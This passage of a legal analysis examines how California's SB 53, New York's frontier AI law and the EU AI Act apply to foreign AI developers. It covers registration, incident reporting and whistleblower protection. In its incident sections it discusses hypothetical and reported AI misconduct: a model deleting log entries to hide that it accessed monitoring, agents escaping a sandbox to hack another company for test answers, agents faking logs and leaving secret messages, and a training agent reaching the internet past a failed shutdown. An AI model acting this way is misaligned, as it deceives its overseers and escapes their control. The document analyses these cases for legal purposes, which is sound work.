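| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
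| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at deployment |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Whenever they make a statement |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours |

Both states use the same revenue test to identify large developers. In New York, a large developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often, while in California it only has to choose a reasonable schedule and tell the state. As in California, releasing a model abroad can require a transparency report. If New York researchers helped develop the Singapore company's model, selling it only in Seoul could therefore be enough to require a report in New York.

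California has no equivalent to New York's registration requirement. EconoTimes reports that the office, called DIGIT, opened its portal on 10 November 2026. The Attorney General has announced a dedicated unit to enforce the Act. Developers that arrive after the registration deadline of 1 January 2027 get no grace period, because section 1428, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without a current statement. If the Singapore company hires its first New York researchers in March 2027 to work on a frontier model, it should file before they start.

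The statement lists the developer's business names, its main address and any New York offices, its significant owners and three contacts. The contacts don't have to be in New York, and the Act doesn't require a local representative. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

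The scope clause in section 1425 depends on whether a *model* is operating in New York, while the registration rule in section 1428 depends on whether a large *developer* is operating one there. When the Brooklyn evaluator runs the model, the evaluator, not the company, is arguably operating it. The company could then have to maintain a framework for the model without having to register. Section 1428's penalty clause is worded more loosely, referring to "any person" and to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. It probably still reaches only large developers, because the penalty is for failing to file a statement that the section requires.

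The fine of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, which is little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. But section 1428 preserves other penalties, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to "publish or transmit" a required document. A disclosure statement is arguably such a document, so a developer that fails to register may owe more than the daily fine. As in California, the Attorney General's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

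### The developer's other models

Suppose the Singapore company sells one frontier model in New York and keeps a stronger one entirely in Singapore. California's law probably requires the company's framework and internal-use summaries to cover the stronger model once the company does business in California. New York's law describes both duties in the same words as California's.

New York's scope clause supports the opposite result. The Act "shall only apply" to frontier models with a New York link, so the most natural reading is that the framework and the summaries need not cover any other model. The state could argue that the clause only determines which developers the Act covers, and that their duties then extend to every model they have built. Some of those duties, such as internal governance, do concern the whole company. But the clause refers to models, and legislators could easily have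 made it refer to developers instead.

The company still has to check what the stronger model does. If it generates training data for the model sold in New York, it has helped develop that model but has not operated in New York. If it screens requests from New York customers while running in Singapore, the state could argue that it is operating partly in New York, though the wording favours the company if all the screening happens in Singapore.

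Many companies will write one framework for both California and New York. They should specify which of its promises New York's law requires, because New York's Attorney General can seek penalties when a large developer fails to comply with "its own" framework. Promising the same safeguards for every model could lead to disputes about models outside New York's reach. The public register won't settle these disputes, because it lists developers and the statute doesn't require their statements to identify each model.

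### The university exemption

Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are engaged in academic research about AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, without that condition.

The academic research exemption depends on the institution, its location and its activity. A university in Singapore doesn't qualify, even if its research is identical to a New York university's. It needs the exemption only if its frontier model is linked to New York, for example because a laboratory at Columbia runs a copy. Columbia's own research would be exempt, but the Singapore university would have to argue that the scope clause doesn't cover the model. A New York university isn't exempt for work other than academic research, such as selling access to a model.

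A company gets no exemption by working with a university. If professors in New York help write the company's training code, the university has no duties under the Act for that research, but the company may have developed its model partly in New York. The company could argue that an exempt institution's work shouldn't count, but that argument has little support in the text, because section 1426 exempts the institution without treating its work as if it had happened outside New York.

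Under the New York State Senate print of the 2025 bill, if a university transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient became the model's large developer. The 2026 text has no such rule. If a university trains a frontier model and sells it to a company that does no further training, the company doesn't meet the definition of a frontier developer because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The university does meet the definition, and selling the model is probably not academic research, so any duties would fall on the university.

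### Interstate commerce

MultiState suggests that the scope clause could help the Act survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional limit on state laws that burden interstate commerce. The Act excludes models with no connection to New York, so a challenger can't easily accuse the state of regulating them. California would have to ask a court to read a similar limit into SB 53.

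The clause is less useful against the objection that the Act imposes too great a burden outside New York for what it achieves inside. "In part" could subject a model sold only in Asia to the Act because a few researchers worked on it in Manhattan, and its developer could reasonably argue that New York gains little from regulating it. Reading the framework duty to cover a developer's foreign models would increase the burden and weaken the constitutional defence, which is another reason for a court to apply the duties model by model. The Act has a severability clause, so if a court struck down one part, the rest would normally stand.

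### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026 and effective on 1 January 2027, borrows heavily from the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its definitions, thresholds and structure closely track theirs. But the two older laws share their main definitions and differ on territory, so the resemblance doesn't show whether Illinois adopted New York's territorial limit or, like California, included no express limit. A foreign developer would need to check the enacted Illinois text for a scope clause before assuming that a model outside New York's law is also outside Illinois's. If the Illinois law applies, the developer could face significant costs, because the law also requires independent audits.

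## Reporting safety incidents that happen outside the state or the Union

An incident is the only trigger that a developer doesn't choose. The Singapore company's model could be stolen even if the company never releases it. Both state laws require frontier developers of every size to report critical safety incidents. In the EU, only providers have to report, so a model that stays off the Union market could cause a disaster without anyone having to report it to the AI Office.

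### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of incident in section 22757.11, and New York's list has the same wording:

- **Weight theft or tampering.** Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
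- **Deception.** A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of the four kinds of incident is limited to a particular place, so a death in Jakarta counts as much as one in Sacramento. The model doesn't have to be released either. A thief can steal the weights of a model that the company never meant to sell, and a model can deceive its developer while only the developer's staff are using it. Legislators plainly had unreleased models in mind, because the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use.

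It is unclear how much harm the catastrophic category requires. On the natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when an event causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The state could argue that less harm is enough if the event nearly became a catastrophe, for example if engineers stopped a cyberattack on a power grid after three deaths. The catastrophic category is also the only one that covers purely financial damage, though a fall in share prices doesn't count.

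The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the US federal government but not of other governments. If Singapore's armed forces used the model in a lawful operation that went badly wrong, the company couldn't rely on that exclusion. For its whistleblower rules, California's Labor Code has a slightly wider list of incidents, in which theft of model weights also counts if it causes loss of property. That list doesn't govern reports to the state.

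If the company has no ties to California, it can still invoke the presumption that state law doesn't govern events abroad. That argument is weaker if its escaped model attacks a hospital in Fresno, because the state then has injured residents.

### When the clocks start

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
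| New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | DIGIT, the office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Both states, urgent cases | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
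| EU code of practice | Learning that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As under the Act |

The California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes the state's deadline as 15 days from the incident, but under the enacted text the 15 days start when the company discovers it, so a company that discovers a year-old incident today has 15 days from today to report it.

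Section 1422, published as the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), gives two starting points for New York's reporting deadline. It is better read as running the deadline from the earlier one, because otherwise a developer with overwhelming evidence could avoid the deadline indefinitely by putting off a formal decision. California's word "discovering" makes that tactic easier to defend, although a court would be unlikely to accept months of deliberate indecision.

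Neither statute specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. If an engineer in Singapore sees evidence of an incident on Friday and tells a manager on Monday, the state could argue that the company learned the facts on Friday. A company with staff in several time zones therefore needs a rule about whom engineers should alert outside working hours.

The report is short, covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the event involved internal use. A developer can amend it later and so can file on time even with incomplete facts. Both state offices can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, but not with foreign ones, so a report to the AI Office in Brussels doesn't satisfy either state's reporting requirement.

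### Urgent reports about danger abroad

The 24-hour report goes to "an authority" suited to the nature of the incident, including any police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". The wording doesn't limit the developer to American authorities. If an escaped model is interfering with a water plant in Johor, the sensible recipient is the Malaysian authority that can shut off the water, because a report to California officials would do little for people there.

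If the danger extends to several countries, warning one authority may satisfy the statute, which refers to an authority in the singular, but a responsible company would warn each place at risk. It should also file the ordinary report with the state, since the safer reading is that a developer owes both reports, which can go to different recipients and serve different purposes. A developer could argue that the urgent report replaces the ordinary one, because the statute makes the ordinary duty "subject to" the urgent one.

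The 24-hour reporting rules in California and New York have a serious gap, because they apply only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and threaten to use them to make a nerve agent. However imminent the danger, this isn't reportable as weight theft until someone is hurt. Only deception by the model can qualify before any harm occurs. The company would have good reason to call the police, and the law of the country concerned may require it to, but neither state's 24-hour rule clearly does.

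### New York's link is to the model

New York's scope clause requires a link between the model and the state, but the incident can happen anywhere. If five researchers in Manhattan helped build the Singapore company's model and it later causes a death in Jakarta, the company must report the death to DIGIT. The company would have no such duty if the model had no link to New York.

An incident can also create the link. Suppose the model escapes from Singapore and copies itself onto a server in Buffalo, where it keeps running. It is now operating in New York, even though its developer never intended that. The same is true if a thief runs stolen weights on a rented machine in Brooklyn, because the scope clause doesn't specify who must be operating the model. The state has an obvious interest in hearing about a dangerous model running near its residents, although the company could object that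 legislators can't have meant a criminal's choice of server to bring it within the law.

A case in which the model stays in Singapore and sends commands to a Buffalo hospital's computers is harder to decide. The company could argue that the model is operating in Singapore and only its effects are in New York. The state would have a stronger argument if the model installed programs on the hospital's computers to continue its work, although programs written by the model are not the model itself.

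### The EU duty to report serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, together with possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
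- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of Union-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires only providers to report serious incidents. If a Singapore company's in-house model escaped and disabled a hospital in Lyon, the company would not be a provider and would not have to report the incident under that article, although French criminal law and the hospital's own reporting duties might apply. California's definition of a critical safety incident would cover the same event if a patient were injured.

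Once a model is on the Union market, it is less clear whether its provider must report an accident in Brazil. Article 55 has no territorial limit. Article 73, the separate rule for high-risk systems, sends reports to the authorities of the member state "where that incident occurred", which suggests that legislators knew how to tie a report to a place. The provider should report accidents both inside and outside the Union, because a fault that injures someone in São Paulo can injure someone in Lisbon the next day, and a report that arrives only after the Lisbon accident is much less useful. This holds even if, as the provider could argue, the Act exists to protect people in the Union.

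The Commission could also expect a report about an accident during training if the developer already intends to sell the model in Europe, because Recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. This depends on the same disputed reading of "provider" as the early notice under Article 52.

Developers that sign the code of practice have two days to file an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code expressly counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, so it is broader than the state laws on that point.

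### Weights stolen from a data centre in Singapore

On 1 March 2027, thieves copy the weights of the Singapore company's frontier model. The company's security team discovers the theft on 8 March, and nobody has been hurt.

California requires no report by 23 March, because the theft of model weights is reportable there only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York requires none either, even if researchers in Manhattan helped to build the model. If the model is on the EU market and the company has signed the code, the company must send its first report to the AI Office by 13 March. A company that hasn't signed must decide whether the theft is "serious harm to property" caused by an incident of an AI system, a description that fits the copying of a file poorly.

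A large frontier developer also has to check its own framework, which must explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on detection, investigation and external reporting. If the Singapore company promises in its framework to tell the authorities about any theft of weights, California can penalise it for breaking that promise, even though the statute itself doesn't require the report.

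On 10 May, investigators in Indonesia tell the company that a gang used the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers on 3 May, and that a patient died. The theft has now arguably resulted in a death. The company could argue that the gang, not the theft, caused the death, but stolen weights hurt people mainly through what thieves do with them, so by that reasoning almost no theft would fall in the category.

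California's deadline is 25 May. If New York's law covers the model and the company received the news at 9 a.m., its report to DIGIT is due at 9 a.m. on 13 May. A signatory with the model on the EU market has until 20 May. If the gang is still attacking hospitals, the company must also alert an appropriate authority, most naturally one in Indonesia, within 24 hours.

### An unreleased model that deceives its monitors

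In April 2027 the company's engineers are using another unreleased frontier model to write code. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday 6 April, one of them notices gaps in the model's activity log. By 4 p.m. on Friday 9 April, the team has established that the model deleted the missing entries to hide that it had used a password to access the company's monitoring system. On 20 April the risk committee concludes that the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk.

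The model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and nobody was testing it for deception. The remaining element is an increase in catastrophic risk. A model that hides a skipped software test is a nuisance, but one that can switch off its own monitoring could do much more damage unnoticed.

Under California's law, the company would count from 20 April, when it decided that the event met the whole definition, so its report would be due by 5 May. California could argue that the company discovered the incident on 9 April and had only until 24 April. Under New York's law, if the model has a link to the state, the company should count from 9 April, because the facts it had by then probably supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. That report is due by 4 p.m. on Monday 12 April, eight days before the committee's decision. The gaps in the log on 6 April probably weren't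 enough to support that belief by themselves, since a software fault can also lose entries.

The EU Act does not require a report of this incident, even if the model is on the Union market, because deception alone causes none of the harms listed in Article 3(49). The states' definition is wider here.

### OpenAI's escaped models

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how strict the criteria for the deception category are. The definition would apply to them in the same way if the developer were in Singapore.

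In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the event under the shared definition. Nobody was physically injured, so the event could qualify only as deception. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish the task. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because the damage was limited and far from mass injury.

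The exception in California's law covers evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. As Arnold and Llerena point out, OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in describing the law as expressly excluding that kind of evaluation.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack fell below the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. That finding is the closest thing to official guidance on the definition of a reportable incident. A spokesperson added that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office doesn't appear to have explained which element of the definition the hack didn't meet. Its web page has a portal for reports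 from developers and the public, but no advice on incidents abroad.

Later evidence makes Snow's answer a less reliable precedent. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying logs is a much clearer case of deception than breaking out of a sandbox, so the state might decide next time that a developer has to report the same behaviour.

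The second incident happened on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and reached a public chatbot service. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work on its most capable models.

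On those facts, SB 53 probably didn't require a report. OpenAI arguably lost control of the model for a time, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The agent also got around one of OpenAI's controls, and the exception for evaluations wouldn't have applied because this happened during training. But getting around a control counts only if the model used deception, and finding a gap in a filter isn't necessarily deceptive.

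The incident would have been much closer to reportable if the agent had disguised its traffic as permitted requests or altered the records that its monitors relied on. The monitors' quick detection wouldn't have mattered, since the definition covers a model's use of deception to subvert monitoring and doesn't clearly require success. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. It could have pointed to OpenAI's admission that its safety case assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI could have replied that a brief visit to a chatbot is far from causing 50 deaths, and that a precautionary pause shouldn't count against the company that orders it. If the event had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it the same day, the report would have been due by 5 October. New York's law was not yet in force.

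Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to know the answers before it reports, when a report is meant to help the state find them. They would require reports of weight theft and loss of control even without harm, and would let developers send a simple notice first where a full report would hinder the response. Their objection is especially convincing for the deception category, since a company may need weeks to work out what a model was doing. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York can more easily ask for more information, because the New York State Senate text lets DIGIT consider rules requiring it after an incident.

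### Secrecy laws abroad

A foreign developer's home country may forbid the report that California requires. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. In any country, a contract with a defence ministry could similarly restrict what a developer may report.

SB 53 makes exceptions for federal law and for conflicting contracts with a US federal body, but not for foreign law. Its redaction clause applies to the documents a developer publishes, so it doesn't cover incident reports, which aren't published.

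In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order the disclosure of evidence even when a French law prohibited it, though they should weigh the foreign country's interests. By analogy, a foreign secrecy law probably wouldn't completely excuse a developer for failing to report an incident, but a sincere effort to get permission should reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

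In many cases the developer can avoid the conflict, because a short description of a model's behaviour need not reveal where the model was working or for whom. A Chinese developer could also argue that an emergency office isn't a law enforcement body. However, the office may pass the reports to the federal government, even though California exempts them from its public records law. A lawyer in Beijing would want to know this before approving a report. The company should ask for permission in advance, because an approval that takes a month would come too late for a 72-hour deadline.

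### Incidents that nobody reports

In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers didn't mean they had none. The Next Web reported that Meta disclosed a containment failure within days of OpenAI's announcement. Mission Local describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May and the public learned of it only months later, from Reuters.

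Those incidents had victims outside the company who could notice them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and anyone, including a victim abroad, may report a critical safety incident through California's portal. Deception inside a laboratory in Singapore has no outside victim to report it, and the only evidence may be a log on the company's own servers.

California's first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's from 2028. Both will be anonymous and aggregated, so they won't show whether a particular developer reported an incident or had one to report. To penalise a large developer for not reporting an incident, the state would have to prove that the incident met the law's definition and when the developer discovered it, using records that may all be in another country.

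## Whistleblower protection for staff who work abroad

If an unreleased model deceives its developer in a Singapore laboratory, an employee may be the only person who can tell California. SB 53 protects some employees who make such reports. Its rules begin at section 1107 of the Labor Code and apply to frontier developers of every size.

### What the Labor Code protects

The California Legislature limited the protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This covers a researcher who tests whether models evade their monitors and a security engineer who guards the weights, but not a salesperson who learns of a risk from them. The salesperson would have to rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute or regulation.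 The word "employee" probably also excludes independent contractors, although developers often hire outsiders to test their models.

To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger doesn't have to involve a breach of any law. It doesn't have to come from a frontier model either, because the Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk covers foundation models of any size. A safety researcher at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even though the developer doesn't have to report incidents involving that model to the state.

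This provision protects only reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or foreign regulators, so it would not protect a researcher in London who takes the same concern to the British government. It also does not cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, although that office collects incident reports. An employee who goes there would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports of suspected violations to government agencies.

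A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for a permitted disclosure, or "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents one. A confidentiality agreement can still protect product plans, but it can't stop a safety researcher from calling the Attorney General's hotline.

Every frontier developer must also tell its covered employees about these rights. It can post a notice in "any workplace" it maintains, give new staff an equivalent notice and periodically send one to remote staff. Or it can write to each covered employee at least once a year and obtain an acknowledgment. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report.

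An employee who sues must show that the protected report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

### What the text leaves out

None of these provisions specifies where a covered employee must work. Read literally, "any workplace" includes an office in London, and the clause on remote staff contains no requirement about where they live.

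An employee can seek an injunction in the superior court of any county where the violation allegedly occurred or where "the person", presumably the employer, resides or does business. Superior courts are Californian courts, which is a slight hint that legislators seem to have assumed some link with the state. But the employer doing business in California would be enough of a link, so the provision doesn't show that the employee must work there too.

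California courts start from a presumption that state law does not apply to events outside the state. For employment laws, the California Supreme Court has developed a more detailed approach in three decisions.

The California Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011) concerned three software instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and each worked between 20 and 110 days in California over about four years. The court held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked there. It rejected their claims under California's Unfair Competition Law for unpaid overtime in other states. The only Californian link for those claims was Oracle's decision, made mainly at its headquarters in Redwood Shores, to classify its instructors as exempt from overtime. The court reasoned that the unlawful act was failing to pay overtime, since adopting a mistaken classification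 isn't unlawful in itself.

In *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc* (2020), Justice Kruger asked the general question of "what kinds of California connections will suffice" for a particular statute to apply, and the answer can differ between statutes. The case concerned pilots and flight attendants who lived in California but worked mostly in the air, and who wanted the detailed pay statements that California requires. The court held that the pay-statement law applies to people who work mainly in California. It also applies to people who don't work mainly in any one state, provided they do some work in California and are based there, for example at a home airport. Where they lived or paid tax didn't matter.

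On the same day, *Oman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc* (Kruger, 2020) applied that test to a flight attendant based in New York who made short stops in California. The stops were too brief to entitle him to pay statements under California law. But the decision also confirms that an employer whose staff are based in California can't avoid the pay-statement law by having its headquarters elsewhere.

### The 2026 decision on remote workers

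Those cases were about pay, and the court in *Ward* warned that its test might not fit other protections, such as the laws against harassment. A closer comparison is *Saberin v. Alation*, which the California Court of Appeal decided on 30 July 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines* (2026), Pejman Saberin worked from Utah for a California software company, which dismissed him after an arrest in Florida. Saberin sued under two California statutes that restrict how employers use arrest records.

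The court held that the statutes could protect a worker outside California only if the employer's unlawful conduct had a sufficient connection to the state. The unlawful conduct was the decision to dismiss, which two executives had made in Illinois. One of them normally worked in California, but that didn't help Saberin. The California choice-of-law clause in one of Saberin's agreements didn't help either, because California law includes the presumption against applying its statutes outside the state. A human resources employee in California had given some input, but the arbitrator found that it wasn't substantive. According to Holland & Hart's *Good News for California Employers with Out-of-State Remote Workers*, the court worried that counting any minor input would make the rule unpredictable.

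Employers won the case, but its reasoning can help employees abroad. Fliegel and Simons point out in *California Court Answers the Question* that the court didn't rely only on Saberin's home being in Utah. If the executives had made the decision in California, Saberin would have had a much better claim.

No reported decision appears to have settled which test applies to section 1107.1. The *Saberin* test fits it better than the test for pay statements. Where someone works is a natural basis for applying pay laws, because those laws regulate what an employer owes for work. But a ban on retaliation covers how an employer treats someone who speaks up, and legislators wanted dangers brought to light wherever the person who notices them works.

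A respectable argument for the place-of-work test is that the employer's conduct can be hard to locate. In *Ward*, Kruger called a test based on the location of that conduct "hopelessly indeterminate" for wage laws, since one company may decide on, prepare and deliver a pay statement in three different states. A dismissal can be just as hard to locate if five managers in different places agree on it in a video call.

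### Four employees

Suppose four covered employees each warn a superior that an unreleased frontier model has falsified its activity logs to hide from its monitors. Each has reasonable cause to believe this poses a catastrophic risk, and each loses their job a month later.

| Employee | Usual workplace | Where managers decide on the dismissal | Stronger side under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a Californian company | London | London | Company, except perhaps on a gagging policy |
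| Security engineer at the same company | London | San Francisco | Employee |
| Californian evaluator on a six-month posting | San Francisco, temporarily Dublin | Dublin | Employee, narrowly |
| Safety researcher at a Singapore developer with no Californian office | Singapore | Singapore | Company, clearly |

The London researcher's claim is difficult because everything relevant to the dismissal happened in London. The company's headquarters are in California, but that was not enough in either *Sullivan* or *Saberin*. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Court Limits California's Wage-Hour Laws* (2014) reports a similar result for drivers whom a California business hired to work only in other states. The researcher can argue that the danger extends to people in California, whom SB 53 exists to protect. That is a fair point about the statute's purpose, but the same argument would cover a dismissal anywhere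 in the world.

The researcher has a better claim if the company's lawyers in San Francisco adopted a worldwide policy that forbids staff to contact any government. Adopting a policy at headquarters wasn't unlawful by itself in *Sullivan*, but section 1107.1 forbids adopting a policy that prevents protected disclosures, and here the lawyers did so in California. The company could reply that section 1107.1 protects only employees within the statute's reach, but that assumes the statute doesn't reach the researcher, which is the question in dispute. Even if the researcher won on this point, a court might only order the company to change the policy.

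The researcher may also work for a British subsidiary. Section 1107.1 binds the frontier developer, which is normally the company that trained the model. A subsidiary that only employs staff may not count as a frontier developer, and in that case the researcher would have to show that the parent took part in the dismissal.

The engineer's manager receives the warning in San Francisco and decides there to dismiss the engineer. Under the reasoning in *Saberin*, that is probably a sufficient connection, because the manager's decision is the retaliation. The company's best counterargument is that the engineer works entirely in London and British law already governs the job. A court that preferred the place-of-work test could accept it.

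If the San Francisco manager only passes on a decision by the London office, the engineer is in Saberin's position. The same could be true if the manager decides during a business trip to Chicago. That would be an awkward result, because a company could plan the trip to bring it about. The engineer should keep the emails and calendar entries that show who decided, and where.

The evaluator on the six-month posting cannot rely on a home address in California, because the court in *Ward* gave residence no weight. For those six months the evaluator works entirely in Dublin, under a Dublin manager who decides on the dismissal, so the company would win under both the *Saberin* test and a strict version of the test for pay statements. Even so, the evaluator probably has the slightly better case. Pay statements cover periods of about two weeks, so it is natural to ask where someone worked in each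 one. Protection against retaliation concerns the whole employment relationship, which here began in California and was due to continue there. If a posting ended that protection, the company could avoid it by sending an awkward employee abroad and dismissing them a week later.

The evaluator can also cite an earlier suggestion, quoted by the California Supreme Court in *Sullivan*, that some state pay rules may apply to California residents who leave the state temporarily while working for a California employer. But that passage concerned trips within a single working day. The company could add that California's law on workplace injuries expressly covers some workers hurt outside the state, so legislators could have written a similar rule into SB 53 but did not. The evaluator's case becomes weak if the posting has no end date or comes with a new Irish contract, and much stronger if a manager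 in San Francisco approves the dismissal.

The Singapore researcher can rely on little beyond the statute's silence about staff who work abroad. The developer may fit the definition of a frontier developer, and an escaped model could injure people in California, but no court has suggested that such a danger brings a dismissal in Singapore under the Labor Code. Sending the report to the Attorney General in Sacramento wouldn't change that, because the retaliation the statute forbids would still happen in Singapore. The Attorney General could, however, use the information.

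Employees abroad can ask for a contract clause that expressly gives staff everywhere the same protection as section 1107.1. This would be a much better basis for a claim than the choice-of-law clause in *Saberin*, which, according to Mayer Brown, failed partly because it didn't provide for anything beyond ordinary Californian law. A company that posts the Californian notice in its London office should say whether it is promising that protection, since staff may risk their jobs relying on it.

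### Protection under other laws

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, whether or not they work on safety. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, they can go to the press. In November 2025, the AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports about general-purpose models, which people can use anonymously.

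The directive is less useful for a model that stays off the EU market, because the report must concern an infringement and a developer that isn't a provider has few duties to breach. But the person reporting needs only reasonable grounds to believe there is an infringement. If one of the Singapore company's Paris engineers reports that the company is wrongly treating its internal coding agent as exempt, the engineer can be protected even if a court later agrees with the company. National law may also go further than the directive. French law, for example, protects people who report a threat to the public interest, even if it doesn't involve a breach of EU law.

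Anyone in Singapore can send the AI Office a tip, but protection against dismissal comes from the national laws that implement the directive. Of the four employees, only the evaluator in Dublin can realistically claim it. Ireland's whistleblower act also covers dangers to health and safety, wherever they arise, so the evaluator may have a simpler case in Ireland than in California.

The two London employees can't use the directive, because the United Kingdom left the EU and never implemented it. Their main protection is the Employment Rights Act 1996, which covers reports of danger to health or safety and of breaches of legal obligations, including those under another country's law. A warning to the employer qualifies for protection fairly easily. A report to California's Attorney General, the outside report that would be most useful to California, has to meet stricter conditions because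 the Attorney General isn't among the bodies that British law designates to receive them.

According to MultiState, the final version of New York's frontier AI law omits the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, protects employees, not only safety staff, who report a suspected violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But New York courts may be less willing than California's to protect someone who works abroad for a manager in the state. In *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), New York's highest court rejected discrimination claims by a man who worked in Atlanta, although he alleged that his employer had decided to dismiss him in New York City. The court required the discrimination to have an impact within New York. If courts read section 740 the same way, the London engineer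 would be less protected with a manager in Manhattan than with one in San Francisco.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect people who report AI security flaws and violations. Before relying on it, an employee would need to confirm that Congress has enacted it and that it covers work abroad. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law, didn't protect an Argentine who worked for the company's Latin American subsidiaries.

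The Singapore researcher has the fewest options. Singapore has had no general whistleblower statute, only protections in particular laws, such as its anti-corruption act. The researcher could report anonymously to California or the AI Office, but if only six people had access to the falsified logs, the company may still be able to work out who sent the report.

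## Five worked cases of what a foreign developer can avoid

The table sorts the main duties in the three laws by what triggers them. The last column is for a large developer that trained a frontier model abroad and lets only its own staff there use it. "Yes on the text" means the statute's wording covers such a model, whether or not a court would apply it that far.

| Trigger | Duty | Law | Reaches a model trained and kept abroad? |
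|---|---|---|---|
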